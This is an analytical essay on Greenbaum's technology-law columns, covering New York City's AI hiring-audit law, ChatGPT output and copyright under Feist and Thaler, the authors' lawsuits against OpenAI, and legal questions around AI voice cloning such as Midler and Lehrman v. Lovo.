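Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The sample leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates. The low numbers don't prove that anyone broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's, so two companies can use identical software and only one will need an audit.

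Greenbaum passes on the idea that a human should always be in the loop for decisions about people's careers, but under this rule a New York employer can avoid the audit by saying that a recruiter gives the software's score no more weight than the interview. The recruiter may in fact follow the score every time, and an applicant has no way to find out. The rule also shows the limits of law as code. A programmer could easily put the test's three fairly clear conditions in an app, but the answer would depend on what the employer typed in.

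The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 possible problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department in charge. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

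The published audits show mixed results for the tools. In *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below that level. The findings differ partly because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%. Both findings may also be too favourable. Auditors told researchers in a related study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In addition, 83% of the audits Gerchick and colleagues examined lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If those applicants resembled the others, 28% of the ratios could be below 0.8, and in the worst case 70% could.

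This supports the complaint in Greenbaum's column that the bill did not go far enough. The other objection he reports, that passing an audit could legally protect a bad tool, is weaker. The law sets no passing score, so no tool can pass. The law also does not protect an employer from a discrimination suit, and a low ratio on a public website could help the person suing. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a client to publish nothing and risk the city's fine.

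The audits are more useful as publicity. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone. Other audits used invented applicants, some with randomly generated scores. Several companies that used HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, posted audits that seemed to share one underlying analysis. The law lets employers pool their data, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from such an audit how the tool treats JetBlue's applicants.

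New York's law also puts its duties on employers, though vendors usually hold the training data and are the only ones who can change the software. The EU's AI Act covers both employers and vendors. It classes recruitment software as high-risk and requires its makers to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed both groups' duties for this software to 2 December 2027, just over six years after Greenbaum's column.

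## 2022–2023: ChatGPT, copyright and copied voices

In three of his last columns for CTech, Greenbaum asks who owns what an AI makes and who is responsible when it uses something that belongs to someone else.

The first column, *Israel's space race has an IP issue that needs its own exploration*, came out on 2 September 2022, after NASA called off a launch of its Artemis Moon rocket. In it, Greenbaum looks for a legal way around patents in orbit. A US patent normally applies only within the United States, but since 1990 US patent law has also covered spacecraft under American jurisdiction or control. Greenbaum says only Germany reportedly has a similar rule. A company might escape US patents by registering its craft elsewhere, much as shipowners use flags of convenience. He suggests Israel, whose patent office received about 8,100 applications a year, compared with 660,000 in the United States.

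The advantage might not last. Greenbaum expects patent owners to file in Israel if companies start launching there. Foreign registration may also fail to protect a craft that its owner runs from California, because the statute covers "jurisdiction or control", as quoted in Foley & Lardner's *Private Space Activity and the Advantages of U.S. Patents*. *These Are Not the Droids You're Looking For*, a guide from the law firm MBHB, advises patent owners to word their claims around commands that a user sends from the ground in the United States.

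Greenbaum also asks whether an AI can infringe a patent, and whether the people behind it would escape liability if it had rewritten its own program. The company operating it probably wouldn't, because US law doesn't require a direct infringer to have known about the patent. It therefore matters little that nobody planned what the program did. He is more convincing when he says that infringement by an opaque program would be hard to prove.

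### ChatGPT as a compiler

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people were soon posting its poems and stories online. In *Can we talk?*, published in CTech on 8 December, Greenbaum begins by observing that most countries leave such texts in the public domain because a program produced them, although copyright would protect the same texts if a person had written them. He calls this "a blatant bias and untenable dichotomy".

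In 2020 he had suggested treating the AI as an employee. Now he tries the law on compilations, which are works made by selecting and arranging existing material, such as anthologies or telephone directories. He proposes that ChatGPT's answers are compilations of what people had already written.

American courts used to protect even a plain list of facts if gathering it had taken enough work. The U.S. Supreme Court ended this "sweat of the brow" doctrine in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Feist had copied listings from the white pages of Rural, a local telephone company, for a directory covering a wider area. The court held that nobody owns facts, however much effort goes into collecting them. A compiler can own only an original selection or arrangement, and originality requires at least a little creativity. Rural's alphabetical list of all its subscribers didn't qualify,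 although Rural had a valid copyright in the directory as a whole because of its foreword and some original material in the yellow pages. Greenbaum notes that Israeli law also distinguishes between an original arrangement and the information in it.

He then applies *Feist* to ChatGPT. The facts and ideas in its answers come from other people, so only the way ChatGPT presents them could give the output a copyright of its own. Every answer Greenbaum got had "the same rigid structure", so the presentation might be as uncreative as alphabetical order. If so, the output gets no copyright, and the bias disappears, because copyright law wouldn't protect an uncreative compilation by a person either.

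### Problems with the compilation theory

There may have been no bias to remove. Copyright has always depended on a text's origin as well as its content. If two poets independently write the same poem, each owns a copyright, but someone who copies it out does not. The fact that identical texts get different treatment therefore doesn't settle whether a machine's involvement should matter.

Greenbaum's evidence that ChatGPT is a compiler is the answer it gave when he asked how it worked. It said that it selects the most probable of the possible responses, that it doesn't generate "original content or creative works", and that copyright doesn't cover its answers. Greenbaum writes that the chatbot "admits" this. A person's admission is good evidence because they know what they did and usually have a reason to hide it. ChatGPT couldn't examine its own workings. It produced this answer the same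 way it produced all its others, and it was no authority on copyright law.

OpenAI gives a better account in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by authors. In training, the program gets an excerpt such as "drink red wine with" and assigns a probability to each word that might follow, perhaps 35% to "chicken" and 20% to "beef". The real next word serves as the right answer, and training repeats the step millions of times with different excerpts. To answer a question, the finished program generates one word, adds it to the text so far, and predicts the next. It doesn't choose among complete responses, although ChatGPT told Greenbaum that it did. OpenAI also says the program doesn't store the excerpts.

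OpenAI had an obvious interest in stressing that last point. It also says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT conversation logs reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. The figure covers only those books, and OpenAI tries to block such copying, so it is weak evidence of how much the model could reproduce without the safeguards. Still, most of what ChatGPT writes seems to be new sentences based on patterns it learned from other people's writing, which isn't much like an anthology.

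Even if Greenbaum is right that the answers are compilations, he has moved from compiling facts to compiling expression, which has different legal consequences. Copyright Law Casebook (2014), a teaching blog, explains that a compilation of copyrighted works doesn't affect the copyright in those works. An editor who collects poems by living poets may own the selection but still needs permission to print each poem. So if ChatGPT were compiling protected writing, its answers wouldn't all be free for anyone to use, and some might infringe. Greenbaum doesn't address infringement, though it is the more expensive question for OpenAI.

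Greenbaum also adds a word to a quotation from *Feist*. He writes that the white pages lack "the modicum of [human] creativity" that copyright requires, and his argument depends on the bracketed word. Rural's listings failed because alphabetical order is obvious, and they would have failed whether a person or a machine had arranged them. Some of ChatGPT's poems would meet that standard. Only the word "human" excludes them, and adding it brings back the different treatment of people and machines that the theory was supposed to remove.

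### Authorship after the column

His conclusion has held up better than his reasoning. The main American case is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist behind DABUS, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. Under the act, a copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's rights can pass to a widow or children, and a transfer needs the owner's signature. The court accepted that not all of these rules fit every human author, since many have no children, but reasoned that together they make little sense for a machine. It also noted that the act elsewhere treats machines as tools. The human-author requirement also rules out Greenbaum's idea from 2020, because an employer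 can take over the authorship only of something a human made.

The court also answered the complaint about bias, which came from Thaler rather than Greenbaum. Copyright rewards authors so that the public gets more works, and machines don't respond to economic incentives. The people who use them do, and they can still own what they create with a machine's help. The law can therefore treat people and machines differently even if some machine-made texts aren't dull.

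On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This ended Thaler's case but didn't make the appeals court's reasoning binding nationwide.

Thaler had insisted that his machine worked alone, and he argued too late that he was the author himself, so the case doesn't show how much a person has to contribute. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a person has determined enough of its expressive elements, and writing a prompt is not enough. A person can, however, hold copyright in creative changes to the output or a creative arrangement of it. HHR Art Law's *Copyright Office Issues Second Report on Generative AI* (2025) quotes the office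 as saying that this copyright doesn't extend to the AI-generated material itself.

Compilation law can, however, help human compilers. In February 2023, less than three months after the column, the Copyright Office reconsidered *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. It protected the text and the author's selection and arrangement of words and images, but not the pictures themselves. If Greenbaum had arranged ChatGPT's best Yiddish poems in a book, he might have held copyright in their selection and order, but anyone else could still have reprinted a single poem.

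### When the output resembles someone's book

Courts have since reached the question that Greenbaum left aside. In October 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York considered ChatGPT outputs based on the novels of George R.R. Martin, one of the authors suing OpenAI. Dike, Ding and Webb describe two of these outputs in *Authors' Copyright Battle Against OpenAI Survives Motion to Dismiss*: a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*, and an outline for an invented sequel in which Lady Elra, a distant relative of the Targaryen family, raises an army to claim the Iron Throne.

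OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim that such outputs infringe. He refused because a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to Martin's work in plot, setting and characters. He had earlier found that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the originals. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he explained that the summaries repeated only elements that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts, and differed from the articles in style, tone and length.

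The compilation theory blurs this difference between facts and expression. The ruling also means that an answer might infringe without copying a single sentence, so OpenAI's tiny percentage for copied text is less reassuring.

Stein decided only that the authors' claim was plausible enough to continue. He didn't consider fair use, the defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on it without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. The question was still open that month. OpenAI relies on two California rulings that using books to train a language model was highly "transformative", meaning it served a new purpose. Those rulings concern training, though, and a company could win on that and still lose over a particular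 chatbot answer. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, and the authors allege that OpenAI trained its models on at least hundreds of thousands of books.

### Whose voice is it?

The last column on CTech's lists, *Microsoft's new voice mimicking AI VALL-E presents both opportunities and risks*, is dated 22 January 2023. Microsoft had announced VALL-E, a system that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second sample. It converts speech into short codes called tokens, predicts new tokens much as ChatGPT predicts words, and turns those into sound. Greenbaum reports that it preserves the speaker's timbre and emotional tone.

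He worries that people will use it to get past voice locks or to make deepfakes, a concern from his 2019 columns. He writes that, "fortunately", Microsoft's principles on responsible AI had led it to withhold the code. He doesn't mention that Microsoft had been the Zvi Meitar Institute's partner on its ethics course. His praise is reasonable, but the decision bound only Microsoft, and any other company could build and sell a voice cloner.

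Greenbaum turns to the right of publicity, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name, image or voice. Israel's Supreme Court recognised it in 2004 in *Aloniel v. McDonald*, a dispute between the company that runs McDonald's restaurants in Israel and the basketball player Ariel McDonald. Greenbaum says the court took the right beyond the existing protection of privacy. A 2016 ruling, in a case about Israeli companies allegedly using Salvador Dalí's name commercially, made the right transferable and extended it for years after a person's death. These cases were about names, so they don't show whether imitating a voice infringes the right.

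Greenbaum finds better guidance in two American cases. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the singer Bette Midler in a dispute over a car commercial. After Midler declined to take part, the advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. The court held that it is unlawful to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. In 1992 Tom Waits won over $2.5 million from the snack company Frito-Lay, which had used an imitation of his gravelly voice in a Doritos commercial.

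Right after discussing *Midler*, Greenbaum quotes a California statute against using another person's voice in advertising, as if the ruling rested on it. Midler actually won under judge-made law. The court held that the statute didn't help her because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's own. This matters for VALL-E because a court has to decide whether a clone is the person's own voice or a close imitation. If it is an imitation, *Midler* protects famous singers but does little for anyone else. Greenbaum notes that French law protects the voices of unknown people too.

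### The parody test

Comedians on *Saturday Night Live* and its Israeli counterpart, *Eretz Nehederet*, imitate famous people, apparently without legal trouble, and Greenbaum asks why software should be treated more harshly than a human impressionist. He borrows copyright's distinction between parody and satire to separate acceptable uses from others. A parody uses a work to comment on that work, while a satire uses it to comment on something else. Fair use protects parody more readily because the work's owner is unlikely to permit a parody, and because a parodist needs that particular work, while a satirist could usually have used something else.

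He suggests the same test for voices. If a comedy show uses VALL-E to make a prime minister's voice recite a list of broken promises, the use may be lawful, because the joke is about the prime minister and wouldn't work in a stranger's voice. A company that copies a newsreader's voice from television to read out instructions in its navigation app could infringe under Greenbaum's test, because the instructions have nothing to do with the newsreader and any other clear voice would do.

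The test works well for these cases and less well for others. Impressionists often use a politician's voice to satirize something else, such as airlines or the price of housing, so a strict version of the test would threaten some of the comedy Greenbaum wants to protect. He also describes an infringing use as one where "any other voice would have been equally useful", but the advertisers in *Midler* hired a soundalike because they wanted her voice in particular. It would be better to ask only whether the speech is about the person, though a fake recording of a candidate confessing to a crime could still pass because it is about the candidate. Greenbaum limits his suggestion to publicity law, so the candidate could still sue for defamation.

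A 2025 New York case, *Lehrman v. Lovo*, resembles the navigation example. Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami summarise it in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*. Two professional voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr to buyers who promised not to use them commercially. But the buyers were working for Lovo, which sells synthetic speech. Lovo cloned the actors' voices and offered them to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman".

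The judge dismissed the actors' copyright claim over the clones because copyright protects a recording, not the voice in it, and so doesn't cover a new recording that sounds almost the same. He let them continue with a claim under New York's civil rights law, which forbids using a person's name, image or voice for advertising or trade without permission. Lovo argued that the claim missed the law's one-year deadline, but the judge replied that Lovo was arguably copying the voices again each time its software generated a new clip.

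Greenbaum's test would give the same answer, since Lovo's customers wanted a pleasant voice and weren't commenting on Lehrman or Sage. But the judge asked whether the use was commercial and unauthorised, and didn't need the comparison with parody. He thought that excluding digital clones from the law would defeat its purpose. The actors also didn't have to be famous, whereas under *Midler* they would have. This was another early ruling, on whether the claims could go ahead. Unlike most people, the actors had written promises from the buyers, so they could also sue for breach of contract. Someone whose voice Lovo had taken from an online video would have had no such promise.

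Greenbaum ends the column by remarking that attempts to have AI treated as the equal of human creators are, for now, failing. He thinks a successful fair use defence of an AI-made parody might begin to change that. It's hard to see why it would, since the defendant would be the comedian or broadcaster, and the defence would succeed because the joke was about its target, regardless of whether a program or an impressionist supplied the voice.
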